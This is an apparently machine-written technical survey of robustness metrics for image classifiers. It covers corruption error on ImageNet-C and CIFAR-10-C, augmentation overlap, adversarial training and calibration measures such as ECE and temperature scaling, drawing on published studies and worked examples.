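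## Corruption error: accuracy on noisy, blurred and weathered images

Corruption error is a model's error rate on images with common kinds of damage, such as blur, fog or JPEG compression, usually divided by the error rate of a reference model. Many of these corruptions change an image far more than adversarial attacks are usually allowed to. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test sets, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C.

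### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted versions of each validation image in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Software creates these versions by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five severities.

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot (random variation in the light itself), impulse (isolated wrong pixels) |
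| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Where possible, the software varies the damage from image to image, so each image gets a different fog pattern. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. Every model is tested on the same damaged images, and gradient masking can't affect the results, just as it can't affect results on random noise.

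Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so even the noise images contain slight compression damage. Some researchers generate the corruptions in memory instead, which can change the scores, especially for corruptions that affect fine detail.

The benchmark is meant to test a model on corruptions it hasn't trained on, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation. Some papers average over all 19, and their scores aren't comparable with averages over 15.

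### Three ways to score the same errors

Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and R(s, c) the error rate of the reference model. For ImageNet-C, the reference is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ R(s, c), with both sums over the five severities.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, but it also gives more weight to the easier ones. If AlexNet errs on 50% of images under one corruption and 90% under another, one extra percentage point in the tested model's error adds 2 points to the first CE but only 1.1 to the second.

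The relative version subtracts each model's error on clean images:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [R(s, c) − R(clean)].

Its average over the corruptions is the relative mCE. Retention is simpler and needs no reference model:

retention = accuracy on corrupted images / accuracy on clean images.

These scores can rank two models differently, as an invented example with a single corruption and severity shows.

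| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 40% | 24% | 30% |
| Error on corrupted images | 80% | 60% | 62% |
| Corruption error | 100% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Relative corruption error | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Retention | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Model A makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, so it is the better choice for classifying them. Corruption adds 36 points of error to A and 32 to B, so B degrades less. The relative score measures this loss in percentage points, and retention measures the proportion of clean accuracy that remains. These two measures can also rank models differently. A model that falls from 50% to 30% accuracy loses fewer points than one that falls from 90% to 65%, but it retains only 0.60 of its accuracy, compared with 0.72.

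The choice of score changed the main conclusion of the original paper. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%, but a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that architectures had become more accurate on corrupted images mainly because they had become more accurate in general. The comparison slightly disadvantages ResNet-50, since AlexNet misclassifies 43.5% of clean images and has less accuracy to lose. Larger networks did better on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, has an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

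Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, point out that a model that always predicts the same class has a perfect relative mCE of 0. Its retention is also 1, the best possible score. Both scores therefore need to be reported with clean accuracy. For CIFAR-10-C, which has no standard AlexNet baseline, Kireev and colleagues report plain average accuracy.

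Corruption accuracy also varies more between training runs than clean accuracy. In *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing*, Siedel, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a CIFAR-10 network five times with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen transformation to each image. The standard deviation was 0.16 points for clean accuracy and 0.43 for corruption accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the standard deviation for corruption accuracy was 0.94. A half-point gap in corruption accuracy between two single runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

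### Augmentations that resemble the test corruptions

A training method can score well on ImageNet-C because its augmented images look like the test images, even when the exact test corruptions are excluded from training. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 models without any blurred images and tested them on motion blur. Models trained on geometric transformations, such as shifts, did much better than the baseline, while colour changes gave no benefit. The augmentation overlaid several transformed copies of an image, and a stack of shifted copies looks like a blur.

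Resemblance was measured by running 100 images through a trained network before and after each transformation and averaging the change in the network's last hidden layer. Two transformations are similar if their average changes are close. The minimal sample distance is the distance from a corruption to the closest of 100,000 randomly sampled augmentations.

The measure uses the closest sample because a network needs only a few similar examples. When a network was trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, its error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. A measure based on the average augmentation would miss this effect.

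Mintun and colleagues then tested all 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. The Spearman correlation between minimal sample distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, with brightness among the exceptions. Augmentations closer to a corruption therefore generally led to fewer errors on it.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on unfamiliar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least similar to ImageNet-C, without looking at how any augmentation method performed on them. They matched the difficulty so that a baseline ResNet-50 has almost the same error on the new set, ImageNet-C-bar (57.7%), as on ImageNet-C (58.1%). The next table shows how many percentage points each method takes off the baseline's plain error rate (not mCE).

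| Training method | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (transformations chosen by automated search) | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized ImageNet (images repainted in other styles) | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in a square patch) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment (images distorted by an altered network) | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

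Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps more than half of its gain and Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. Methods with a wider variety of transformations generally keep more of their gain, probably because they are more likely to produce something similar to a new corruption.

Five networks whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent decline on the new set, and three of them did better, so the set isn't simply harder for robust models. But the size of the gains depends on which corruptions the set contains. Without two of the ten, Patch Gaussian's error would be 57.2% and the baseline's 57.4%. One of those two is a noise that Mintun and colleagues admit is conceptually similar to impulse noise, although it was far away by their measure.

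They recommend splitting corruptions, like data, into separate sets for tuning and final testing. The four extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C aren't enough for this because they resemble the main 15. Resemblance is a problem only when the score is meant to predict performance on unknown corruptions. For example, a company whose cameras produce motion blur has good reason to train on it.

### Replacing ImageNet-C for web-scale models

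Models trained on images from the web have a similar problem, since blurred and compressed pictures are common on the web. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer new to such models. Recent models score close to the maximum, and it isn't clear whether they generalise better or have seen the test corruptions in training.

Their replacement has six new distortion types, designed to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web-scale collections such as LAION. They report that it is considerably harder for current models, including Gemini and GPT-4o. The best models still match or outperform the best human observers.

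LAION-C uses distortions chosen because they are rare, so it measures how well a model handles unfamiliar images and is a poor guide to its error rate on common corruptions. Its distortions will also become familiar if its images or similar ones enter later training sets. The older benchmarks are still a fair test for a network trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, provided its training augmentations don't resemble the corruptions being tested.

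### Adversarial training with a smaller radius

Before 2021, most researchers believed that adversarial training did not improve corruption accuracy or even reduced it. Kireev and colleagues noticed that earlier papers had tested public robust models without adjusting the perturbation radius used in training. They trained their own ResNet-18 models at a range of radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

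On CIFAR-10-C, standard training gives about 74.5% accuracy. Adversarial training at the usual L∞ radius of 8/255 gives 73.8%, but a radius of 1/255 gives 82.7%. Increasing the radius lowers clean accuracy and eventually corruption accuracy too. At small radii, a single gradient step per image is enough, so adversarial training needs only about twice the computation of standard training.

The model trained at 8/255 would compare better on retention. If its clean accuracy was near the 84% that PRBench measured for similar training, its retention is about 0.88, compared with 0.78 for standard training. It probably loses much less accuracy under corruption, but starts from a lower clean accuracy.

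The following table gives each method's accuracy, in percent, at its best setting. The full version of AugMix includes an extra loss term that penalizes inconsistent predictions.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
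| Gaussian noise on every image | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half of the images | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix without the extra loss | 95.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 | 52.3 |
| Full AugMix | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| Full AugMix with feature perturbations | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

Adversarial training helps a good deal on CIFAR-10-C but hardly at all on ImageNet-100-C, where the 0.2-point gain from L∞ training could easily be chance. AugMix, which uses no adversarial examples, does better on both. Kireev and colleagues got the highest scores by combining AugMix with their own form of adversarial training, which perturbs the network's internal features as well as the image.

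They chose each method's settings by its accuracy on the 15 test corruptions, which normally makes a method look more robust than it is. They report that tuning on the four extra corruptions led to the same results, but those corruptions also resemble the test ones.

The two rows for Gaussian noise show that the details of noise training matter a lot. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 almost always has an L2 length close to 2.8. A network trained only on such images gets almost no examples closer to the originals, and its loss was lowest at about the noise level used in training. Leaving half of the images clean largely corrects this. But Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, so neither row is a fair test of generalisation.

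The effect of L2 adversarial training also varies by corruption, which the averages don't show. It helps most with JPEG compression, pixelation, elastic stretching and zoom blur, but it lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, even at the smallest radius tested (0.01). A radius of 0.1 gives the highest average accuracy, but the best radius is 0.05 for frost and 0.5 for impulse noise.

It is surprising that such a small radius helps at all, because most corruptions in CIFAR-10-C have an average L2 length between 2 and 13. However, a corruption's length is a poor predictor of how much it lowers accuracy. At the highest severity, brightness has a greater L2 length than fog (13.0 compared with 10.2), but fog lowers accuracy much more.

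Higher accuracy on corrupted images doesn't guarantee higher accuracy under other changes. AugMix without the extra loss gains 4.8 points on ImageNet-100-C but loses 1.7 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object.

### Learned weather on traffic signs

Standard augmentations use fixed operations such as rotation and colour changes. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead trained a classifier on images from a generator, a separate network that adds realistic weather to a photograph. The generator takes an image and a list of numbers that control how the weather looks. The paper compares three ways to choose these numbers: at random, by taking the most damaging of ten random draws, or by running a ten-step PGD attack on the numbers.

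The experiments used CURE-TSR, a dataset of traffic signs in 14 classes, with snow and rain at five severities. The classifier was a small network with two convolutional layers. The next table gives its accuracy in the heaviest rain, averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9 |
| PGD adversarial training, radius 8/255 | 54.0 |
| AugMix | 29.7 |
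| Generated rain, random, severity 5 | 59.2 |
| Generated rain, worst of ten, severity 5 | 59.5 |
| Generated rain, PGD, severity 5 | 62.8 |
| Generated rain, random, severity 2 | 66.1 |
| Generated rain, PGD, severity 2 | 70.2 |

In the heaviest snow, the three generator methods all reached about 76% accuracy after training at severity 5, while AugMix reached about 55%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random generation as an alternative to PGD that requires less computation, with no statistically significant loss of performance. That holds for snow, but in rain PGD was 4.1 percentage points more accurate (95% interval 1.0 to 7.2).

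The comparison with AugMix is less fair than it looks. The generator appears to have learned the same kinds of weather as the test images contain, so the methods that use it were trained for those corruptions and AugMix was not. AugMix also ran without its extra loss, which added 7 points on ImageNet-100-C in experiments by Kireev and colleagues. The adversarial training used the radius that they had found too large for CIFAR-10-C.

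Even so, AugMix scored 28 points below training on clean images alone. An augmentation that does well on ImageNet-C can evidently lower accuracy on another kind of corruption, at least when the network is small and part of the method is missing.

### Recent scores on familiar and unfamiliar corruptions

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) changes the network's filters instead of its training images. Early in training, the method compares how the first group of filters responds to clean and altered images. It keeps the half whose responses change least and replaces the rest with copies of the kept filters, shuffled and either flipped or transposed. Training then continues as usual, with almost no extra computation.

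Each cell below gives the value without the method, then with it. Clean accuracy and mCE are in percent, and a lower mCE is better. The modern recipes use stronger augmentation and better optimisation.

| Network or training | Clean accuracy | mCE, ImageNet-C | mCE, ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.7 / 74.5 | 76.7 / 72.4 | 79.4 / 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 / 74.9 | 72.8 / 68.1 | 74.8 / 75.4 |
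| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 80.7 / 79.5 | 66.5 / 61.5 | 66.1 / 65.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Base, modern recipe | 84.0 / 82.9 | 53.6 / 50.7 | 53.1 / 50.1 |

Clean accuracy falls in every row while mCE on ImageNet-C improves, so the improvement can't come from higher overall accuracy. Much of the gain doesn't carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. ResNet-50 gains 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, and with AugMix the ImageNet-C-bar score gets slightly worse. Only ConvNeXt-Base, a larger and more recent network, gains equally on both. The modern recipe by itself improves ResNet-50 by 10.2 and 13.3 points, considerably more than the new method.

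### Corruption error and worst-case robustness

Corruption error averages a model's errors over image damage that doesn't depend on the model, so low corruption error doesn't imply high adversarial accuracy, or vice versa. On CIFAR-10-C, networks adversarially trained at 8/255 are no more accurate than networks with standard training, even though the latter have no adversarial accuracy against perturbations of that size.

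Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that other researchers had already broken, on short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting or brightening. Fine-tuning with the defence still made the network's predictions change 41% less often.

Gaussian noise is an exception, because errors under noise do imply that adversarial examples exist. Kireev and colleagues cite a 2019 proof of this by Ford and colleagues. Suppose a model errs on a share p of the noisy versions of an image, where the noise has standard deviation σ. Then at least half of those noisy versions lie within an L2 distance of

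−σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of an error, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and p is below one half. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23.

Lowering the error rate to one in a million increases the distance only to 0.48, which is still within the usual L2 limit of 0.5. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on noisy images and still have errors within an attacker's reach. The formula applies to typical noisy versions of an image, not to the clean original, which may be farther from an error. It also assumes Gaussian noise, so it gives no such bound for fog, blur or snow.

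## Calibration: whether confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicts, matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The model gets its probabilities from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each class score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Calibration matters when people act on the confidence, for example by sending every image below 90% to a human for checking.

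Good calibration doesn't require high accuracy. A model that is right on 60% of images and always gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right on 95% and always gives 100% is not. Calibration also differs from adversarial robustness. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that robustness depends on how far an input must move before the prediction changes, while calibration depends only on the output probabilities.

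### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. If n of the N predictions fall into a bin, then

ECE = Σ (n / N) · |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

The next table shows an invented example with 100 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Accuracy minus confidence |
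|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 20 | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| 60% to 90% | 30 | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Above 90% | 50 | 96% | 90% | −6 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 percentage points, or 0.08. The model is under-confident in the first bin, where it is right more often than its confidence implies, and over-confident in the other two.

ECE doesn't show whether a model is over-confident or under-confident. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, therefore use a signed ECE, which leaves out the absolute value, so a positive result means under-confidence and a negative one means over-confidence. (Their printed formula reverses the subtraction, but their text and results follow this convention.) The example has a signed ECE of 2 − 3 − 3 = −4 points, which equals its overall accuracy, 78%,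 minus its average confidence, 82%. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a signed ECE of zero doesn't prove that a model is calibrated. The ordinary ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the signed ECE.

The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If we merge the first two bins in the example, the new bin has an average confidence of 68% and an accuracy of 66%. The ECE drops from 8 points to 4, although no prediction has changed.

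Narrower bins prevent this cancelling but contain fewer predictions, so chance affects their measured accuracy more. In a bin of 25 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model with 80% confidence, the measured accuracy will typically be about 6 points too high or too low. ECE counts these deviations as calibration error. Fifteen bins of equal width are a common choice, but a confident network puts most of its predictions into the top bin. Adaptive versions of ECE choose the bin edges so that each bin holds about the same number of predictions.

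ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is low. A model that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" with 10% confidence has an ECE of zero, because a tenth of the images are cats. Under a successful attack, accuracy is close to zero and ECE nearly equals average confidence, so a model can get a low ECE by having low confidence on every image. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) warn in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* against reading much into ECE when accuracy is below 50%. In their tests on CIFAR-100 under PGD, the average ECE was 0.216 for standard networks and 0.231 for adversarially trained ones, even though the standard networks were wrong on most images.

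### Temperature scaling

Much miscalibration is easy to correct after training. Temperature scaling divides all the class scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

probability of class c = exp(score of c / T) / Σ exp(score of i / T), with the sum over all classes i.

A temperature above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. For scores of 4, 2 and 0, confidence is 87% at a temperature of 1 and 67% at a temperature of 2. Changing the temperature, like any rescaling of the scores, does not change the model's predictions or its true vulnerability to attack.

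Researchers choose T on held-out images, usually by minimising the cross-entropy loss. Kireev and colleagues instead tried a grid of temperatures and kept the one with the lowest ECE. One temperature can correct a model that is over-confident or under-confident at every confidence level, but it can't fully correct a model like the one in the example, which is under-confident at low confidence and over-confident at high confidence.

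### The evidence that adversarial training improves calibration

Kireev and colleagues also measured calibration on CIFAR-10-C, for standard training and for adversarial training at the small radii that had given the highest accuracy. They fitted the temperature on uncorrupted images. All figures are percentages.

| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
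| Standard training | 74.6 | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 82.7 | 10.8 | 6.7 |
| Adversarial, L2 | 83.4 | 10.5 | 5.8 |

Adversarial training clearly lowers ECE here, probably because it raises accuracy much more than it raises confidence. If a network is over-confident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. Under this assumption, average confidence on corrupted images is 91.2% with standard training and 93.9% with L2 adversarial training.

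ECE kept falling as the training radius grew, even after accuracy on corrupted images started to fall. Choosing the radius by ECE alone would therefore favour a less accurate model. The improvement was less consistent on ImageNet-100-C, where ECE was 10.0% for standard training, 9.4% for L2 adversarial training and 12.4% for L∞. Accuracy was below 50% for all three.

Grabinski and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They took 71 adversarially robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard and compared them with networks of the same architectures trained without adversarial examples. They report these average ECEs on CIFAR-10:

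| Models | Clean images | PGD attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.674 | 0.681 | 0.664 |
| Adversarially robust | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.213 |

The first figure, 0.67, can't be an ordinary ECE. The standard networks are about 95% accurate on clean images, and the paper describes them as highly over-confident. Because confidence can't exceed 100%, an over-confident network with that accuracy has an ECE of at most about 0.05. Strong under-confidence could produce 0.67, but only two of the standard networks have notably low confidence, far too few to explain the average.

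The paper's definition of ECE might explain the discrepancy, though this is a guess. It raises each gap to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The ordinary ECE has p = 1. With 95% accuracy and over-confidence throughout, the result can't exceed 0.05^(1/p), so p would have to be about 8 or more to reach 0.67. As p grows, the result approaches the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin, which could easily be 0.67 in a bin with only a few images.

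The value for robust models, 0.189, is plausible as an ordinary ECE. Ledda and colleagues tested 15 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from the same leaderboard, whose signed ECEs on clean images average 0.19. The models' ordinary ECEs must be about as large or larger. An over-confident standard network with 95% accuracy can't have an ECE above 0.05, so these adversarially trained models are probably worse calibrated than ordinary ones on clean CIFAR-10 images.

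### Less confident when wrong, but not better calibrated

Grabinski and colleagues make a narrower claim in their paper's title, that robust models are less over-confident, and this claim doesn't depend on the ECE figures. They define over-confidence as a model's average confidence when it is wrong, and under-confidence as 100% minus its average confidence when it is right. By their measure of over-confidence, the claim held on clean, attacked and corrupted images.

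A model can improve on this measure while its ECE gets worse, because

average confidence − accuracy = over-confidence × error rate − under-confidence × accuracy.

The invented figures below show how.

| | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 85% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 80% | 45% |
| Average confidence when right | 99% | 70% |
| Average confidence overall | 98% | 66% |
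| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 3 points (over-confident) | 19 points (under-confident) |

The standard network is much too confident in its mistakes, but they are so rare that they add little to its ECE. The adversarially trained network is less confident when it is wrong, but it also has low confidence in the many predictions it gets right. Grabinski and colleagues note that robust models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

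Catching errors depends more on whether confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Grabinski and colleagues report an AUC of 0.93 on clean images for a standard WideResNet-28-10 and 0.88 for an adversarially trained one. Under PGD, the AUC falls to 0.28 for the standard network and rises to 0.96 for the adversarially trained one. The 0.28 is based on few correct predictions, because the standard network gets almost nothing right under this attack, but the network's confidence clearly doesn't help identify its errors.

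On CIFAR-10-C, confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions better in robust models on average. The separation was weaker for corruptions that change an image's colours or contrast, such as fog and brightness.

### The evidence that adversarial training worsens calibration

*Beyond Accuracy*, which compares 326 ImageNet models, found a slight trend toward worse calibration with adversarial training. The average calibration error was 0.0056 for 11 standard models and 0.0068 for their adversarially trained counterparts. This is weak evidence of harm, because the p-value was between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in 10% to 20% of such comparisons even if adversarial training made no difference. Across all 326 models, the study found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration error.

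*Beyond Accuracy* also compared three standard networks with robust versions of the same architectures, to try to reproduce the earlier improvement. The average ECE was 0.272 for the standard networks and 0.088 for the robust ones. The paper concludes that adversarial training improves calibration in this small group of models but worsens it in a broader group.

The two comparisons use different metrics as well as different models. The 0.272 and 0.088 are ordinary ECEs, while 0.0056 and 0.0068 are geometric means of the ECE and an adaptive calibration error. The adaptive error averages gaps calculated separately for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Most of these gaps are tiny because the model assigns most classes a probability close to zero. An ECE of 0.04 and an adaptive error of 0.0004, for example, give a geometric mean of 0.004. The two pairs of figures are therefore on different scales,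 and part of the reversal may come from the change in metric.

The ECE of 0.272 is also surprisingly high. The same study reports 0.05 for ResNet-152, and a network that classifies three-quarters of its images correctly can't have an ECE above 0.25 from over-confidence alone. At least one of the three standard networks may therefore be strongly under-confident. If so, adversarial training didn't improve the average ECE only by reducing over-confidence.

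### Why adversarial training can cause under-confidence

Ledda and colleagues tested 23 adversarially trained models, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet, and found that 21 were under-confident on clean images. Signed ECE ranged from −0.01 to 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and from −0.01 to 0.19 on ImageNet. They didn't test standard models for comparison, so these results alone don't show how much of the under-confidence comes from adversarial training.

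They also offer a theoretical reason to expect it. Suppose there are two classes, and images like x belong to class A with probability z. Standard training with unlimited data leads the model to give A a probability of exactly z. In adversarial training, an attacker can lower the probability of the true class by some amount β, whichever class that is. The loss on x is then

−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β),

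where α is the probability that the model gives A without an attack. Setting the derivative to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1).

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the best α is 0.74. The model would be right 90% of the time on such images but report only 74% confidence. The formula always moves α towards one half, because an attack on a confident prediction produces a large loss when the label turns out to be the other class. The argument treats β as fixed and covers only two classes, and Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

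Under-confidence offers some protection against attacks that raise a model's confidence so that a doubtful prediction escapes human review. Ledda and colleagues ran such an attack using 150-step PGD, with limits of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. It left only 5 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models over-confident on average, by at most 6 points. Four of the eight ImageNet models became over-confident, by 12 to 28 points. An attack that lowers confidence raised the largest signed ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.39 to 0.44, and could overload human reviewers with correctly classified images.

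### Extreme confidence can hide vulnerability

Miscalibration can also inflate adversarial accuracy, because confidence very close to 100% causes gradient masking. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) showed that text classifiers have a similar problem. It occurs even under attacks that use only the predicted probabilities, because these barely change as the attacker alters the text.

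They trained the language model DeBERTa to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then made an over-confident copy by dividing the model's scores by a very small temperature, which left the copy exactly as vulnerable as the original.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. In the last column, the attacker chose a temperature that calibrated the model on a validation set, used the rescaled model to search for adversarial examples, and then tried them on the original model. All figures are percentages.

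| Model | Clean accuracy | Average confidence | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 88.96 | 97.08 | 17.82 | – |
| Over-confident copy | 88.96 | 99.98 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
| Standard training with gradient normalisation | 88.56 | 99.96 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 99.97 | 56.54 | 18.36 |

The copy appears three times as robust as the original, but rescaling removes the whole gain. The last two rows show that this can happen by accident. DDi-AT, an adversarial training method, normalises the gradient when it updates the weights. Raina and colleagues traced the method's extreme confidence to this step, and adding it to standard training had a similar effect.

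Extreme under-confidence can also hide vulnerability. A copy of the model with about 50% confidence on every review had an accuracy of 32.18% under DeepWordBug, which changes individual characters, compared with 20.11% for the original. Calibrating the copy before the attack lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 31.52%, while searching for the temperature that made the attack most successful lowered it to 21.98%. A thorough evaluation should therefore try several temperatures, since the best one for calibration isn't always the best for the attack.

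Raina and colleagues also found a gain that remained after rescaling. They trained with a temperature of 200, which forces the network to separate its class scores more widely to reach the same confidence. This raised accuracy under TextFooler, measured after calibration, from 18.79% to 26.83% without training on adversarial examples. Clean accuracy fell by one percentage point.

### Calibration near the decision boundary

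Qin and colleagues studied the link between robustness and calibration within a single model. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and used an attack to estimate each test image's L2 input margin. They then split the images into ten equal groups by margin and measured calibration in each.

Accuracy and confidence both rose with distance from the decision boundary, but confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. Expected calibration error (ECE) was generally highest for the images that were easiest to attack and close to zero for the hardest. On ImageNet, however, even the easiest images to attack were fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that its larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

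The networks' confidence therefore doesn't fall enough near the decision boundary to match their lower accuracy there. This is a correlation across images, so a training method that enlarges margins won't necessarily improve calibration. The under-confident models that Ledda and colleagues tested are evidence against assuming that it will.

Qin and colleagues used the result to improve label smoothing, a method that replaces the usual training label with a less certain one. With ten classes and a smoothing value of 0.1, the true class gets 0.91 instead of 1, and each other class gets 0.01. Their version ranks the training images by how easily an attack succeeds on an ordinary network, divides them into groups, and sets a separate smoothing value for each group. If confidence exceeds accuracy in the matching group of validation images, the method smooths that group's training labels more.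 They report better calibration than with earlier forms of label smoothing, particularly on images that differ from the training data. They use the attack only to rank the images and never train the network on adversarial examples.

### How mixed labels change confidence

Mixup, CutMix and RICAP, which combine several images into one, also give the network less certain labels. Suppose mixup blends 70% of a cat image with 30% of a dog image. The label is then 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog, and the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network predicts exactly those probabilities. That prediction has a loss of 0.61, while predicting 0.99 cat and 0.01 dog has a loss of 1.39. With an ordinary cat label, the loss always falls as the predicted probability of "cat" rises, for example from 0.36 at a probability of 0.7 to 0.01 at 0.99.

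Cropping, cutout and random noise keep the original label, so they have no such direct effect. They can still change calibration by changing how often the network is right.

Whether lower confidence helps depends on the network and the test images. Suppose a network has 95% accuracy and 98% confidence on clean images, and 75% accuracy and 91% confidence on corrupted ones. If mixed labels lower its confidence by 11 points on both sets without changing its accuracy, the gap on corrupted images shrinks from 16 points to 5, but on clean images the network goes from 3 points over-confident to 8 points under-confident. The same change would worsen the calibration of an adversarially trained network that is already under-confident.

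Qin and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixup improved calibration by preventing over-confidence. They also cite a 2019 study by Snoek and colleagues, which found that better calibration on familiar data usually doesn't carry over to data unlike the training set. So better calibration on clean test images isn't enough to predict calibration under fog or blur.

*Beyond Accuracy* compared five standard ResNets with versions trained under two modern recipes, which combine data augmentation with longer training and a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Average ECE rose from 0.040 to 0.085 with the 600-epoch recipe and to 0.103 with the 300-epoch one, but the recipes change too many things at once to show whether augmentation was responsible. In a larger group of 19 networks, both recipes lowered the study's combined calibration error, from 0.0044 to 0.0030 and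 0.0026. The two comparisons used different metrics and different sets of models, so it is unclear why their results differ.

### Comparing models before and after temperature scaling

ECE before temperature scaling is the right measure for someone who will use a model's probabilities as they are. It is less suitable for comparing training methods, because temperature scaling can remove general over-confidence or under-confidence with very little computation. If one method has a lower ECE only before scaling, that difference is little reason to retrain a network.

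The CIFAR-10-C results from Kireev and colleagues show why it helps to have ECE both before and after temperature scaling. Scaling lowers the ECE of standard training from 16.6% to 11.3%, close to the 10.5% that L2 adversarial training achieves without it. But scaling also lowers the ECE of the adversarially trained network, to 5.8%. The gap between the two methods is 6.1 points before scaling and 5.5 after, so very little of it comes from general overconfidence that a single temperature could correct.

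The comparison by Grabinski and colleagues uses only the original softmax probabilities. Temperature scaling might reverse some of its results, since a temperature below 1 could considerably improve the calibration of an under-confident robust network.

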